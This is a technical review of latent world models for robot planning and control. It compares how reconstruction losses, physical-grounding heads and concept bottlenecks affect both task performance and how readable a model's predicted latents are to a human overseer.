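A decoder with a blocked gradient can still draw good pictures if other losses have kept the information. MuDreamer's decoder redrew the scene easily when the background was plain. When driving videos played in the background, it drew the robot's body correctly but replaced the video with a blur or a single colour. This is ideal for controlling the robot but worse for an overseer, because the training that removed the cars could also remove a person walking behind the robot if neither rewards nor actions had ever depended on people. A reconstruction loss with an open gradient would at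 least push the encoder to represent the person, though the encoder might lose some information about the robot as a result.

### The two experiments on Push-T

MuDreamer and R2-Dreamer replace reconstruction with another training signal, so they compare two signals. They don't add a reconstruction loss to a model that already works without one. Both published experiments that do use Push-T, and in both the added loss harmed the agent.

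LeWorldModel's scores of 96% before the drop and 86% after it had margins of 2.8 and 7.5 points. Maes and colleagues suggest that the prediction loss already captures what planning needs, and that reconstruction adds visual detail irrelevant to control. However, the evidence for the drop is weaker than the two scores suggest. If each score comes from three training runs, as in their separate test of training variance, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends from about 6 points in the decoder's favour to about 26 points against it.

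Zhou and colleagues found a success rate of 92% when the decoder was separate and 80% when its gradient reached the predictor. They don't report how much these rates vary between training runs. If they used 50 test episodes, as in their main experiments, the rates correspond to 46 and 40 successes, and luck in the choice of episodes would produce a gap that wide about 15% of the time. I would not dismiss two results in the same direction, but both come from the same task.

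The capacity argument cannot explain the second result in its usual form. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so the loss could not crowd anything out of the encoded image. It could only change the predictor. Training the predictor on both losses minimizes something like

$$\|\hat z - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\|D(\hat z) - x\|^2 .$$

If the decoder draws even the true latent $z$ slightly wrongly, the second term has a nonzero slope at $\hat z = z$ and pulls the prediction away from the true latent towards one that produces a better picture. The planner measures distances between latents, so this displacement makes its plans worse. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a better decoder should do less harm.

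### What removing the loss takes away

Dreamer depends on reconstruction much more than these models do. *MuDreamer* describes the loss as essential to Dreamer's performance. Morihira and colleagues removed Dreamer's decoder without replacing it, and the resulting agent did worse than R2-Dreamer on the 20 standard tasks. MuDreamer depends similarly on the value and action predictors that replace reconstruction. Its average score fell from 784.7 to 628.8 without the value predictor, to 648.0 without the action predictor, and to 505.4 without either.

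According to Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), earlier agents without reconstruction consistently underperformed on challenging benchmarks. *New paper* announces Dreamer-CDP, a Dreamer variant that closes the gap by predicting the next latent representation, as a JEPA does.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, found that reconstruction can be useful even in a model like LeWorldModel, which already has such a prediction loss and uses SIGReg to keep its latent from collapsing. Their method, LS-MBPO, uses LeWorldModel's type of encoder and SIGReg, and adds a decoder with an open gradient. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. This network stays frozen while a small second network learns to correct its movements by practising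 in the world model's rollouts.

On LIBERO Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, the frozen network alone succeeded in 52.0% of trials, and the corrections raised this to 71.2%. When Tang and colleagues removed the image reconstruction loss and retrained everything, the improvement was smaller. They conclude that reconstruction preserves information useful for learning a policy.

The agent doesn't use the decoded images, which are of limited quality. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues fed them back to the frozen network during rollouts, and the agent learned less than when the rollouts stayed in latent space. The benefit must therefore come from the loss's effect on the latent. The loss may keep more of the scene in the encoder's output, or it may improve the rollouts, because Tang and colleagues apply it to every predicted latent over several recursive steps. Applying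 the loss only to latents that come directly from the encoder would distinguish these two explanations.

### Do planners and policies need different latents?

Tang and colleagues noticed the conflict with LeWorldModel and proposed a way to resolve it: planning benefits from a compact latent without unnecessary detail, while learning a policy benefits from a richer one. There is a good reason to expect this when the planner scores a rollout by its distance to a goal. Split the latent into a part $u$ that matters for the task and a part $v$ that does not. The score is then

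$$\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 = \|\hat u_H - u_g\|^2 + \|\hat v_H - v_g\|^2 .$$

Suppose one push leaves the cup short of the mark (task error 4), but the shadows on the table nearly match the goal photograph (detail error 1). Another push puts the cup exactly on the mark, but the arm casts a different shadow (task error 0, detail error 6). The planner chooses the first push, which is worse for the task, because its total error is 5 rather than 6. A policy network with the same latent as input can learn to give $v$ no weight. MuZero's value network can too, which is consistent with MuZero performing no clearly worse when it was given a decoder.

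Two other results fit less well. Planning with DreamerV3's latents, which were trained with reconstruction, worked perfectly in Zhou and colleagues' two navigation tasks, so extra detail does not always harm a planner. DreamerV3 itself acts from a learned policy, yet reconstruction ruined its performance when videos played in the background. Although a policy can ignore detail it does not need, it has no way to recover information which that detail has displaced from the latents.

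*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested planning and policies on the same world models. The models were trained to predict video from about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm, each with one of six frozen encoders. Three encoders had been trained to reconstruct images. The other three, which the paper calls semantic, had other kinds of pretraining that capture what a scene contains. In the planning test, a search had to recover the robot's actions from the latent they led to. Over four steps, its error was 0.54 to 0.66 with the reconstruction encoders and 0.42 to 0.52 with the semantic ones. In the policy test, an existing robot policy acted inside the predicted videos, and two vision-language models judged whether it had succeeded. Its success rate was 17 to 24% with the reconstruction encoders and 21 to 34% with the semantic ones.

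So semantic latents were generally better for both planners and policies, which does not fit the proposed split between them. With a larger world model, the policy gap narrowed for two of the reconstruction encoders while the planning gap remained, which fits the proposal somewhat better. But neither result is strong evidence about decoder losses, because the policy was already trained and saw decoded pictures, and the encoders differed in their training data and latent size. Size alone may explain much of the difference between encoders. When Nilaksh and colleagues compressed the semantic latents from over 1,000 numbers per image patch to 96, the four-step planning error rose to between 0.53 and 0.55, about the same as with the best reconstruction encoder.

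The direct test would be to train one world model with and without the decoder's gradient, then use each version both to plan by latent distance and to learn a policy. None of these studies did that, so the proposal remains a plausible explanation of two papers' results, with some evidence against it as a general rule.

### Loss weights, latent size and tuning

The weight of the reconstruction loss could also explain part of the conflict. Dreamer's loss sums the errors of thousands of pixel values but includes the error of only one reward, so observations can easily dominate. *HarmonyDream* (2024) reports that learning suffers when either observations or rewards dominate, and its method adjusts the weights automatically during training. If so, the best setting may lie between no reconstruction loss and one that dominates. Maes and colleagues report only one setting with the loss switched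 on, as do Zhou and colleagues.

Latent size may also explain why the reconstruction loss harms LeWorldModel. Even without a decoder, the model's performance on Push-T drops when the latent has fewer than about 184 numbers. The standard model has 192, which leaves little spare capacity for anything a reconstruction loss might add. LS-MBPO combines a separate latent for each camera, which may give it more capacity. Repeating the LeWorldModel experiment with a latent two or three times as large would take little compute. If the harm disappeared, capacity would be a better explanation than the difference between planning and policy learning.

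Tuning may matter as much as either. The usual SIGReg weight is close to the best value that Maes and colleagues found for the model without a decoder. Adding a third loss changes the balance, so the best weight may be different. The reverse concern applies to LS-MBPO, whose settings come from a model with a decoder. In nearly all these ablations, the version the researchers designed performed at least as well as the alternative. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong, because people naturally spend more effort on the version they intend to publish.

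The large effect of moving backgrounds is the hardest to explain by tuning or chance. It is a reason to be wary of using plain pixel reconstruction to make predictions readable when a robot works in a cluttered room. In a simple scene, the reconstruction loss could lower performance by ten points, have no effect, or even help.

| Study | Task | Agent | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | Push-T | plans by latent distance | add reconstruction loss | 96.0 ± 2.8% → 86.0 ± 7.5% |
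| Zhou and colleagues | Push-T | plans by latent distance | let decoder gradient reach the predictor | 92% → 80% |
| *MuDreamer* | 20 control tasks, plain backgrounds | learned policy | replace reconstruction with value and action prediction | 739.6 → 784.7 |
| *MuDreamer* | same tasks, video backgrounds | learned policy | same replacement | 83.6 → 517.0 |
| Morihira and colleagues | 20 control tasks | learned policy | replace reconstruction with a correlation loss | about equal |
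| Morihira and colleagues | 5 tasks with tiny objects | learned policy | same replacement | much better |
| Morihira and colleagues | 20 control tasks | learned policy | remove the decoder without a substitute | worse than with the correlation loss |
| Tang and colleagues | LIBERO Long | learned corrections to a frozen policy | remove reconstruction loss | smaller improvement |
| Nilaksh and colleagues | real-robot recordings | planner and existing policy | use semantic instead of reconstruction encoders | generally better on both |

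## Can a latent be trained to reveal named physical quantities?

A reconstruction loss preserves a quantity only to the extent that the quantity changes the pixels, whereas a grounding loss trains the latent to encode a chosen quantity directly. During training, a small extra network called a head estimates the quantity, such as the gripper's angle, from the latent. Training uses the error between the estimated and measured angles to correct both the head and the encoder. The gripper's angle is a good test case because Maes and colleagues found, using probes, that LeWorldModel hardly represents it.

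### Two heads on one latent

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, added two heads to LeWorldModel and called the result PSG-JEPA, for physical state grounding. The encoder, the predictor and the SIGReg regularizer stay as they were. The first head, $H_s$, takes one latent and predicts the robot's measured state $s_t$: its joint angles, the state of the gripper, and the position and orientation of the hand. Over a training window of $T$ frames its loss is

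$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{MSE}\big(H_s(z_{t+i}),\, s_{t+i}\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The second head, $H_\Delta$, takes two latents that lie $k$ frames apart and predicts how far each joint turned in between, $\Delta q_{t,k} = q_{t+k} - q_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamic}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=0}^{T-k-1} \mathrm{MSE}\big(H_\Delta(z_{t+i}, z_{t+i+k}),\, \Delta q_{t+i,k}\big).$$

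With the four-frame windows that Yan and colleagues used, this covers three pairs one frame apart, two pairs two frames apart and one pair three frames apart. They could have had the second head predict the robot's actions instead. But different actions can take an arm from one pose to another, so the same pair of latents would have several right answers, whereas the change in joint angles has only one. The full loss is

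$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWorldModel}} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamic}}).$$

Yan and colleagues discard both heads after training, so the heads don't slow the finished model. They wanted a better latent for control, which doesn't require the heads once training is done. An overseer would have to keep the state head or fit a new one. Fitting a new one takes little work if labels are available. Keeping a head is also practical. Tang and colleagues' robot agent decodes the robot's joint state from every predicted latent during imagined rollouts and passes it to the network that corrects the movements, so an overseer could record those values.

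### Readability and planning improved for different reasons

On Cube, a simulated task in which an arm moves a cube, a linear probe recovered the gripper's orientation from PSG-JEPA with a correlation of 0.94, and a nonlinear probe with 0.98. Without grounding, neither probe exceeded 0.11. DINOv2, the pretrained encoder inside DINO-WM, reached about 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.94 leaves a typical error of about 10 degrees if the angle varies by 30 degrees. The correlation for the joint angles improved less, from 0.71 to 0.83, although they were on the list too.

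Agents also performed better with PSG-JEPA's latents. For planning, Yan and colleagues trained a small network that takes the current latent and a goal latent and outputs an action. After five passes through the training data (epochs), it succeeded in 95.0% of trials with PSG-JEPA's latents and 80.7% with LeWorldModel's. Even after 100 epochs, it reached only 89.7% with LeWorldModel's. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, a learned policy improved from 77.7% to 85.3%. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, including pouring water, the average rose from 60.0% to 79.3%. With 150 trials per model, this difference is nearly four standard errors, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain it.

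The ablation does not support the conclusion that the agents did better because their latents were more readable. Readability here is the average correlation that linear probes reached for the robot's state and for changes between frames.

| Heads used in training | State | Change | Planning | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| state head only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% | 80.3% |
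| transition head only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| both, neighbouring frames only | 0.86 | 0.74 | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| both, first and last frame only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 93.7% | 81.2% |
| both, all distances | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% | 85.3% |

The state head alone restored nearly all the readability and improved planning by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The transition head alone brought nearly all the planning gain but left the robot's state as hard to read as before. The planner is probably the reason, since it infers the movement between two latents and the transition head has already trained the encoder for almost exactly that task. This planner also never runs the predictor, so the 95.0% is little evidence about planning by rollout. On LIBERO-Goal, the four partial versions are too close to rank.

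For oversight, the row with only the state head is still encouraging, since the latent became readable and the agent did not get worse.

### A model that lost the ball it controlled

In some environments a model works only with grounding. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it and a white ball bounces by itself. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. LeWorldModel succeeded in 1.1% of trials. Its latents differed from frame to frame, so they had not collapsed, but the distances between them reflected only the white ball's position (a rank correlation of 0.40, against −0.001 for the red ball). Even a nonlinear probe recovered the red ball's position with a correlation of only 0.06.

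Zhu and colleagues call this "physical representation laziness". Both terms of LeWorldModel's loss allow it. SIGReg requires the latents to spread out, and the white ball's movement can provide the spread. The prediction loss measures error only in what the encoder has kept, so leaving out the red ball doesn't increase it.

Their remedy is a head that recovers each object's bounding box $b_i$, consisting of the position, width and height of a rectangle around the object. Several white balls look alike, though, and have no natural order. A head that had to list them as ball 1, ball 2 and so on would incur a loss for correct positions in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a spectral target:

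$$y_t = \sum_i \big[\cos(W^\top b_{t,i}),\ \sin(W^\top b_{t,i})\big],$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix of frequencies. Swapping two balls leaves the sum unchanged. Adding up the plain positions would also have this property, but balls at 2 and 8 would give the same total as balls at 4 and 6. Sines and cosines at several frequencies can tell these cases apart.

Adding the head raised success from 1.1% to 92.4%. With three white balls, success rose from 2.7% to 81.2%, and with six it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. These are the largest gains from grounding in any of these experiments, in a game where the ungrounded model almost always failed.

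Nobody can read a list of sines and cosines directly, so an overseer would have to convert it back into boxes. In a further experiment Zhu and colleagues avoided this by training the head to output the balls' positions. They then kept the head after training, applied it to every predicted latent in a rollout, and added a penalty to the planner's score whenever the red ball came within a collision distance of a white one:

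$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{t,j} \max\big(0,\ 2r - \|\hat p_t^{\,\text{red}} - \hat p_{t,j}^{\,\text{white}}\|\big)^2 .$$

Here $r$ is a ball's radius and the $\hat p$ are the head's estimates. With five white balls and the larger training set, the share of trials without a collision rose from 79.8% to 90.6%, so using the readings prevented about half of the collisions. On average, the red ball stopped slightly further from the target. The same calculation would work for a cup and a glass if the glass were on the list.

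### Reading a plan means reading predicted latents

Anyone who wants to know what a push will do before the arm moves must read predicted latents, as the collision check did. Yan and colleagues applied the state and transition heads only to encoded latents. Their predictor became more accurate, with a squared error 67% lower after 30 steps on Cube, but they did not test whether the gripper's angle could still be read from the predicted latents.

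A linear head $W$ shows how a reading can get worse between the present and a prediction. Write $e = \hat z - z$ for the predictor's error. Then

$$W\hat z - s = (Wz - s) + We .$$

The bracketed term is the head's error on a real frame, and a grounding loss on encoded latents makes it small. The term $We$ is the prediction error in the directions the head reads. The ordinary prediction loss weights errors in all 192 directions equally. If turning the gripper by 90 degrees moves the latent by only 0.3 in some direction, an error of 0.1 in that direction adds 0.01 to the squared distance but shifts the reading by 30 degrees.

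Man, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, therefore ground both kinds of latent. A small recurrent network $Q$ goes through a sequence of latents and estimates the physical state at each step, using a memory of the earlier ones. It processes the encoded latents and the predicted latents separately, and each sequence has its own loss:

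$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWorldModel}} + 0.09\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred-state}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} .$$

The last term makes the latent insensitive to changes in brightness and colour. A separate head for predicted latents could learn to compensate for the predictor's errors and so hide them, a problem that also affects image decoders. Using one network for both sequences reduces this problem, because a shared head that compensated for those errors would give wrong values for the encoded latents. Zhu and colleagues go further and train their head only on encoded latents, so the error on predicted latents changes the world model but never the head. In the three-ball game, success was 73.6% when they grounded only encoded latents and 81.2% when they grounded both. On Push-T and Cube, the difference was less than one percentage point.

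Man and colleagues measured planning success but not the accuracy of the readings, so their results don't show how much an overseer gains. The memory in $Q$ could also be a drawback, because $Q$'s estimate for the fourth step may come partly from the first three latents, while the planner may score only the last one. Both groups ground predictions one step ahead. Tang and colleagues apply their joint-state decoder at every step of a recursive rollout, which is closer to what a planner does.

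Results from models without grounding suggest that it matters how far ahead a model predicts. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) fitted probes to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel and used them to read rollouts of a pole balanced on a cart, one of the simplest control tasks. For all three models trained on images, the readings diverged from the true path within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds, even though the probes read most positions in real frames with little error. A head that reads latents accurately cannot correct a wrong prediction.

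### Does grounding cost performance?

Four groups, including two not yet introduced, added grounding to LeWorldModel and planned by searching over its rollouts. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a shared nonlinear head and long lists of targets, with 28 numbers for Cube. They also tested four other losses, which the comparison below leaves out. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) used a shared linear head for only the quantities that decide whether a trial counts as a success. On a cube-stacking task, their head reduced the typical error in reading the hand's position from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm. Success required the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal.

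| Study | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | TwoRooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 69.7 → 80.7% | 84.5 → 82.8% | 82.3 → 67.2% | 83.2 → 96.3% |
| Hara and Suzuki | 68.5 → 71.9% | 91.5 → 95.0% | 85.0 → 83.3% | not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | 66.4 → 70.0% | 91.2 → 95.2% | 84.8 → 89.6% | 84.0 → 86.0% |
| Man and colleagues, encoded latents only | 72.8 → 75.4% | 56.9 → 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

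Scores on Cube improved in all four studies. Push-T scores rose in two and fell slightly in two. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a pose, the changes ranged from a gain of five points to a drop of fifteen. The fifteen-point drop is somewhat uncertain because Zeng and colleagues compared their own training run with a published LeWorldModel. Their full method, which includes the other four training losses, brought Reacher back to 82.2%. Man and colleagues' Push-T score rose to 79.4% only after they added the loss for brightness and colour, so grounding alone doesn't explain that gain.

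Which quantities are supervised seems to matter a good deal. In the stacking task, Hara and Suzuki found no significant change from supervising the hand or the cube alone, but a gain of 5 points from supervising both. In a second model, with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, supervising only the hand raised success by 7.1 points, while supervising only the cube lowered it by 7.7. This may be because the planner's score adds up differences over the whole latent, so if grounding makes one quantity take up more of the latent, the others affect the score less. With V-JEPA 2, another frozen encoder, readings improved but success fell.

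PSG-JEPA's losses cover the robot but leave out the block, which is half of the Push-T task. This may be why it succeeded in only 17.3% of trials when Man and colleagues retrained it for Push-T, against 56.9% for plain LeWorldModel. But the original code had no Push-T settings, so Man and colleagues had to write their own, and poor settings could produce the same result.

Hara and Suzuki recommend supervising all the quantities in the success criterion and no others, which never made planning significantly worse in their tests. An overseer's list would also include things the criterion leaves out, such as the glass when the task is to put the cup on the mark. Hara and Suzuki tested two quantities outside the criterion, the hand in Cube and the fingertip in Reacher. Success changed by +0.25 and −1.25 points respectively, and neither change was significant. Adding the glass might therefore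 have little effect on planning, but two tests with one training run each are weak evidence.

### Why one frame cannot show speed

Some quantities stay unreadable even with perfect labels. LeWorldModel's encoder sees one frame at a time, and a frame without motion blur shows where things are, not how fast they move. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a short proof. Let $q_t$ be the positions of everything in the scene, $g$ the camera and $E$ the encoder. Then

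$$z_t = E(o_t) = E(g(q_t)),$$

so the latent depends on positions alone. A cup sliding left and a cup sliding right through the same spot give the same image and the same latent, however large the encoder is. The best a head can do is to report the average velocity of cups at that spot in the training data.

The exception is when position determines velocity. If the arm slows down as it approaches the mark in every recording, a probe can predict its speed from its position. The probe will then score well in tests but output the usual speed if the arm comes in too fast.

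Zhang and colleagues used linear probes on four published LeWorldModels. The probes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but velocities with an R² of about zero, even from three consecutive latents. The proof doesn't rule out recovering velocities from three latents, since differences between positions reveal motion. Yan and colleagues did recover some velocity information from pairs of LeWorldModel's latents. Their linear probe predicted the gripper's opening and closing speed with a correlation of 0.44, and grounding raised this to 0.69. It isn't clear why the two results differ, but a correlation of 0.44 means an R² of at most 0.19, which is too low to rely on.

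The proof also casts doubt on some grounding targets. Zeng and colleagues' target lists for Reacher and Cube include joint velocities, which the head has to read from latents that the encoder cannot put them in, because it encodes one frame at a time. The predictor receives three frames and could provide velocities, but its main loss trains it to match an encoded latent that contains none. This conflict might have contributed to the drop on Reacher, though Cube improved with the same kind of target.

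TI-JEPA, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives motion its own part of the latent:

$$q_t = E_q(o_t), \qquad v_t = M(q_t - q_{t-1},\ q_{t-1} - q_{t-2}), \qquad (\hat q_{t+1}, \hat v_{t+1}) = P(q_t, v_t, a_t).$$

From here on, $q_t$ is a learned code for the pose in one frame. The network $M$ computes the motion code $v_t$ from the differences between three successive pose codes. $M$ has no constant terms, so three identical frames give a motion code of exactly zero. The predictor $P$ has to predict both codes. Training needs no velocity labels, but an overseer needs some to translate $v_t$ into centimetres per second.

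A linear probe on the motion code recovered velocity with a correlation of 0.57 for a freely sliding ball, 0.88 for a pendulum and 0.30 for a cart with a pole. The correlation for the cart rose to 0.91 with an encoder the size of LeWorldModel's. On Reacher, the probe did no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the random forces in that dataset change the arm's velocity faster than the frames can capture, but a test with shorter intervals was inconclusive.

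The models also had to bring an object to a goal and stop it there. TI-JEPA finished 55% closer to the goal on the pendulum and 64% closer on the cart than a baseline that saw only one frame, whereas LeWorldModel's predictor normally gets three. Compared with a three-frame baseline, TI-JEPA finished closer on the cart (0.175 against 0.240) but slightly further away on the pendulum and with the sliding ball. TI-JEPA helps an overseer because motion has a known place in its latent, but the evidence that it is also a better controller is mixed.

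### Labels, and what the list leaves out

Grounding needs measurements of every named quantity. A robot arm's sensors already record its joints, so Yan and colleagues could train on a real robot. Cups and glasses have no such sensors. Zhu and colleagues built a pipeline of pretrained vision models that finds objects in video and draws boxes around them without manual labels, but their main results use exact boxes from the simulator. When they shifted the edges of the boxes by random errors of about 1% of the image width, success in the three-ball game fell from 81.2% to 75.9%. The image must also contain enough information to determine the label. In Hara and Suzuki's Reacher data, the same pose could have joint angles a full turn apart, and no encoder can tell from an image how many full turns a joint has made.

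Someone also has to choose the list of quantities before training, and grounding does little for those left off it. Zhu and colleagues trained on Cube with bounding boxes, which contain no angles. Their linear probe then recovered the gripper's orientation with a correlation of 0.10, the same as without grounding, and the cube's orientation with a correlation of zero. Yan and colleagues included the gripper's orientation in their list and got a correlation of 0.94 on the same benchmark. Grounding can also make one listed quantity easier to read and another harder. In a scene with a red ball and three white ones, it made the red ball almost perfectly readable but lowered the correlation for the white balls from 0.91 to 0.86.

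An overseer of the cup-pushing arm could thus have accurate joint angles for every step of a plan and no information about the glass. A person who knows the table may notice that the glass is missing from a decoded picture, but could not tell this from a row of correct joint angles. The latent may still contain the glass, since a grounding loss leaves the rest of the 192 numbers unlabelled, whereas a latent made only of human concepts has no unlabelled numbers.

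## What happens when the latent consists only of human concepts?

With a side head $H$, such as a physical grounding head, the world model computes

$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat c_t = H(z_t),$$

and the prediction never has to pass through the concept values $\hat c_t$. With a concept bottleneck it computes

$$c_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat c_{t+1} = P(c_t, a_t),$$

so the predictor $P$ receives only concept values and the action. Suppose nobody put the glass on the list. The model with a side head may still predict that the glass falls, without showing it. The model with a bottleneck should be unable to predict the fall at all, which makes it a worse model but a more honest one.

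### Concept-Grounded World Models

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, the Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), for two grid games. In Two Rooms, the agent steps on a button to open a door, then has to reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. For each cell, the latent holds six numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how true it is that the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall, lava, the button or the closed door. The grid is 9 by 15 cells, so the latent has 810 numbers, each with a name. In Ice Slider, the agent slides over an 8 by 8 grid until a rock or the edge stops it. The latent for this game has three concepts per cell, or 192 numbers.

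The encoder computes a cell's values from that cell's pixels alone. It learns which cells contain lava without labels for individual cells, using formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences in which F means "at some step", G "at every step" and X "at the next step". Some formulas come with one yes-or-no label per trajectory. The three in Two Rooms are that the agent eventually reaches the goal, that it eventually steps on lava, and that the door eventually opens. Other formulas are true of every trajectory, such as that there is always exactly one agent, or that a cell contains lava if the agent has just moved there and ended up on lava.

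Gradients need degrees of truth, so training replaces logic with arithmetic. "Not $a$" becomes $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a+b-ab$. F is then a long "or" over the steps and G a long "and". The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_H \mathcal{L}_H .$$

The first loss term compares the labelled formulas with their labels, and the second penalizes violations of the formulas that always hold. The third compares the predicted concept values with those the encoder computes from the next image. The last keeps the values undecided early in training, and its weight shrinks to zero by the halfway point.

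Under one formula, if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall. An encoder can satisfy this by detecting the wall, or by detecting no agent anywhere, which makes the "if" part false. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient through the "if" part. The F1 score for recognizing concepts in Two Rooms (1 means no misses and no false alarms) fell from 1.00 to 0.25 without that block, and to 0.63 without the last loss term.

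### Two moves by hand

The predictor has no learned parameters. It applies written rules, such as this one for the agent's position:

$$\text{agent}'(g) = \bigvee_{d}\Big[\big(\text{agent}(g-d)\wedge d\wedge\neg\,\text{obstacle}(g)\big)\vee\big(\text{agent}(g)\wedge d\wedge\text{obstacle}(g+d)\big)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is a cell, $d$ is the direction of the move, and an obstacle is a wall or a closed door. The agent is in a cell after the move if it came from the cell behind and nothing blocked it, or if it was already there and something blocked the way ahead. The rule for the door is $\text{door}'(g) = \text{door}(g) \wedge \neg\,\text{pressed}$, where "pressed" means the agent and the button share a cell.

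Take three cells in a row. The agent stands on the button in cell A, the closed door is in B, and C is empty. The encoder is slightly unsure and gives 0.95 for the agent in A, 0.90 for the button in A and 0.90 for the door in B. Everything else is 0. The agent moves right, and the rules give

$$\text{agent}'(A) = 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855, \qquad \text{agent}'(B) = 0.95 \times (1-0.90) = 0.095,$$

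$$\text{door}'(B) = 0.90 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.90) = 0.13 .$$

The door blocked the move, but the button has opened it. A second move to the right takes the agent into the doorway:

| | Agent in A | Agent in B | Agent in C | Door closed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After one move | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |
| After two moves | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A reader can trace every number here. For example, the 0.10 in cell C comes from the encoder's uncertainty about whether the door was initially closed. Such uncertainty carries forward through a rollout, so the method depends on an encoder whose initial estimates are nearly certain.

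### What the experiments compare

The trained encoders came close to that. In Two Rooms, CGWM's F1 score was 1.00 both on real images and after 40 predicted steps. With 50 training trajectories instead of 3,200, it was 0.98.

The main baseline was a LeWorldModel with a separate latent vector for each cell. Andreoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on the true concepts, and it also scored 1.00 on real images. For the things that change during a game, the agent and the door, its score fell to 0.86 after 40 predicted steps, or to 0.57 with 50 training trajectories. The original LeWorldModel design, with one vector for the whole image, fell from 0.90 to 0.00 within ten predicted steps. The extra decoder needed to connect its predicted latents to the probe may have caused part of that drop.

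CGWM plans by adjusting the actions to make the formula "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible in the rollout. People can therefore read the planner's objective too, unlike a distance between two latents. Under the rules, lava ends the game, so a plan that reaches the goal in the model also avoids the lava.

| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a door, no lava | 100.0% | 37.8% |
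| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more moves than the shortest solution | 100.0% | 3.6% |

On the full version of Two Rooms, with lava, CGWM solved 96.3% of the games, and with three times as much lava 88.4%.

These gaps are weak evidence of the effect of a bottleneck itself, because CGWM had the exact rules of the game and LeWorldModel had to learn them. For the door that keeps opening and closing, Andreoni and colleagues gave CGWM new rules, while LeWorldModel had only what it had learned about the old door. LeWorldModel did have some advantages, including a reward at every frame and a fresh image every five moves, while CGWM planned the whole game from the first image. A fairer test of the bottleneck would make CGWM learn its own predictor. The third model in the comparison, NeSy-MM,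 has no planner but had the same concepts, rules and labels as CGWM. It reached an F1 score of only 0.78 on real images, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain CGWM's accuracy.

The method requires a deterministic game, concepts that are all visible in a single image, and complete knowledge of the rules. If these conditions hold and the encoder reads the first image correctly, every step of a rollout will be correct. A table with a cup and a glass meets none of them. Someone would have to write down when a push topples a glass, which depends on friction and on where the cup touches it, and a single image doesn't show how fast the cup is moving. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning missing rules from data or adding learned continuous variables, but note that weaker knowledge makes "reasoning shortcuts" more likely. In a reasoning shortcut, the encoder satisfies all the formulas but gives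 concepts the wrong meanings. For example, if two kinds of obstacle obeyed the same rules, the encoder could swap their names and every formula would still be true.

### The names matter, not the zeros and ones

A nearly binary latent is not enough to explain CGWM's readability. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (Bizzaro and Serafini, 2026) also trained a model on Ice Slider with 192 latent values, all strictly zero or one, but its bits have no names. The model is trained only to make each bit vary, keep the bits independent of one another, flip just a few bits per action, and make the next state predictable.

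Swapping two bits or exchanging a bit's 0 and 1 leaves the loss unchanged, as does rotating LeWorldModel's latent space. A model with 64 bits, the size that Bizzaro and Serafini used for a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles, therefore has $64! \times 2^{64}$ versions of its code with the same loss. To read the board, they had to fit a probe with labels. The probe identified the content of a cell with 93% accuracy on real images and 86% after one predicted step. If the errors in the nine cells were independent, the probe would read the whole board correctly about half the time on real images and about a quarter of the time after one predicted step.

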